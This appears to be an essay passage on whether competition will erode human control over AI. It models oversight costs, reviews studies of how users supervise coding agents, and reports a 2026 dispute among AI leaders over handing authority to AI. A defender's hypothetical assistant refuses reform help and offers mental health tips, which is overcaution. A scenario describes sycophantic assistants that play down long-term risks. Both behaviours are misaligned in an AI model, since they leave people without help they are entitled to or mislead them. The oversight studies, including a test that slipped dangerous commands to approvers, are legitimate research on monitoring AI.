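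They were partly talking about different things. The critic didn't expect people to approve each decision. Owners could let AI run their company, ask it now and then whether they were still in control, and keep the right to spend the profits.

The defender then offered a model in which two teams of humans and AIs compete for a week and only the more powerful team survives. Team A's humans ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B's humans ask for the same thing, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. The defender predicted that Team A would survive and that its humans would no longer be in power.

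Team B's condition can only rule out strategies, so it can't make the team stronger. If the teams start level and the condition puts Team B at any disadvantage, Team B loses. But few contests are decided by so small a difference, and the critic proposed one where either team may start up to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely. A small disadvantage then matters only when the race is close. If staying in charge delays Team B by a week, it still wins about 46% of the time, compared with 50% with no delay.

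The critic thought Team B would be at only a very small disadvantage if its AI were aligned, meaning that it reliably tried to do what its principals wanted. The AI could pursue money and influence just as Team A's did, and defer to its humans only on how to use that money and influence in the end. It would also have to keep the humans alive, but the critic estimated that feeding everyone would take about 1% of the world's output. Another participant objected that food alone is a low standard, and that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would take about as much as the world produces today.

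Team B does much worse if nobody has worked out how to align AI. Suppose it spends a month trying and has a one-half chance of succeeding. It then wins the race only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a one-third chance. Its humans end up in charge with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, a third of their original chance. The critic accepted this, but saw it as a danger from misaligned AI, which people had worried about long before the paper.

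### Paying once or paying every week

The critic thought the disagreement was largely about whether keeping people in charge sets a firm back once or repeatedly. Suppose two firms start at the same size and would grow equally fast, except that one waits for human decisions and so falls another 1% behind its rival each week. After a year it is 0.99⁵² ≈ 59% of its rival's size. The table compares this with a single 10% loss, perhaps from pausing to test a new system, and with a weekly loss that starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each week as the firm gets better at oversight.

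| Time | 1% lost every week | 10% lost once, at the start | Weekly loss that shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| 1 year | 59% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 years | 35% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 years | 7% | 90% | 90% |

A firm with a permanent handicap may survive, but after five years it is a fourteenth of its rival's size, so in the long run it hardly matters whether the winner takes all. This matters a great deal when the loss happens only once, because a firm at 90% of its rival's size can do well unless only the largest survives.

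A single pause can still leave a firm far behind if growth is fast. If two firms of equal size both double every year and one pauses for a month, it ends up at 94% of the other's size. If they double every month, it ends up at half.

At least some of the cost is likely to be permanent. Companies keep releasing new models, and somebody has to check each one. The defender expected good evidence of safety to remain expensive even if alignment was solved, so firms willing to skip it would keep winning. Salaries are also a recurring cost. In an example from the same debate, an investor with $10,000 a month can pay for ten automated workers, or for five automated workers and one person.

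People can stay in charge without approving every decision. A board that sets a lender's rules each quarter and can replace its lending program needs about the same number of hours however many loans the program makes. As the lender grows, the cost of the board becomes trivial relative to its business. Where people still catch more mistakes than they introduce, waiting for them may be an advantage. But the board has to understand what happened between meetings, and it will probably learn that from an AI.

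### Asking an AI how to stay in power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, relies heavily on honest advice. Only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the states that matter most. If alignment is solved, they can have truthful assistants that warn them when competition is about to make them lose power. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which could help them cooperate. The guess in the notes is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in a few hands.

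This is reassuring mainly for the few dozen. Even according to the notes, most people could lose their influence once nobody needs their work. They would then have no part in final decisions, although humans would still be making them.

Another question in the notes is whether handing decisions to aligned AI would be bad at all, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. The notes compare human decision-makers to a ten-year-old making big decisions. Parents can decide for a child partly because the child will grow up and take over, but people who hand their decisions to AI may never get them back, which weakens the comparison.

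Even an honest adviser might not help much. The paper's defenders pointed to climate change, where governments have had detailed scientific warnings for decades and still haven't coordinated an adequate response. One of them imagined an assistant that confirms to its user that they are losing power and tells them the remedy is to reform the government. It then refuses to help with the reform because its rules forbid destabilising a government, and offers mental health tips instead.

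People may also choose advisers that don't tell them the truth. As a counterargument, the notes describe a world with about 20 leading AI companies in which most customers prefer assistants that play down long-term risks. The minority who insist on truthful ones use AI less and gradually fall behind. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the less sycophantic chatbot, which is a little evidence against this scenario, but that chatbot wasn't telling them anything as unwelcome as a warning about long-term risks.

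Both sides in the debate see some promise in AI representatives, which would argue for a person's interests as fast as other systems argued for theirs. A representative would need to be as honest as an adviser, and its client would have less chance to notice if it wasn't.

### How often people stop a coding agent

Programmers already have to decide how closely to supervise a fast AI. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to build it. These figures are approximate because an AI model classified the decisions from transcripts. People with more expertise in the task let the agent take about 12 actions per instruction,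 compared with five for novices.

People seem to object to plans and results much more than to single steps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the agent's plans but approve 97% of its requests for permission to take particular actions. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, found that users interrupted the agent in only about 4% or 5% of turns, but pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts once the agent had finished its turn.

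A 97% approval rate might just mean that nearly all the requests were safe. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

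The testers refused only six commands that the automatic check would have allowed, so requiring both kinds of approval would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Real users may be more careful, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product works. Still, users would have to be much more careful than the testers to close a gap that large.

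In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automatic check the default. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row. Many users had already stopped reviewing each step. The Decoder reports that even new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom.

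Among business customers who adopted the automatic check, users submitted about 25% more pull requests, which are code changes offered for review. These users may have been busier programmers to begin with. If the check caused the increase, a software firm that insisted on approving every step would give up a fifth of its possible output. The gap would stay constant unless the firm's rivals used their extra output to grow faster, for instance by improving the AI that writes their code.

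### The dispute of November 2026

The heads of AI companies took up this argument in late 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). Mills also cited the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions, even if that leads to worse decisions.

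People who hold this view point to self-driving cars. Once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, more people will die if humans insist on driving. By Raz's test, the cars' greater safety would be a good reason to let them decide when to brake, but not where to go.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

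Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said he opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also complained that rivals repeat slogans about human control without changing their products, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Axios stood by its report, and the Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

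The three men's stated positions are close. None of them wants AI to govern, and all of their companies are building systems that take over more human work. They also compete for customers, and Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only a week earlier, so each had commercial reasons to sound like the one who would keep people in control.

Amodei's distinction is useful, but many tasks also involve governing people in a small way. When a lender decides on a loan, for example, it exercises power over the applicant. If AI took over thousands of such tasks one at a time, people could lose much of their say without anyone proposing that AI should govern, which is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Amodei does accept some limits on tasks, such as having people supervise AI systems that help build their successors, because otherwise the systems might improve faster than people can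 control them.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks much of the industry already expects AI to take increasing control of companies and governments. He calls this a "silent consensus" and argued against it, speaking for himself, in a Harvard lecture he later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). According to the Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. This belief can help bring the outcome about, because a company that expects its rivals to stop waiting for human decisions has a reason to stop first, even if all of them would rather wait.
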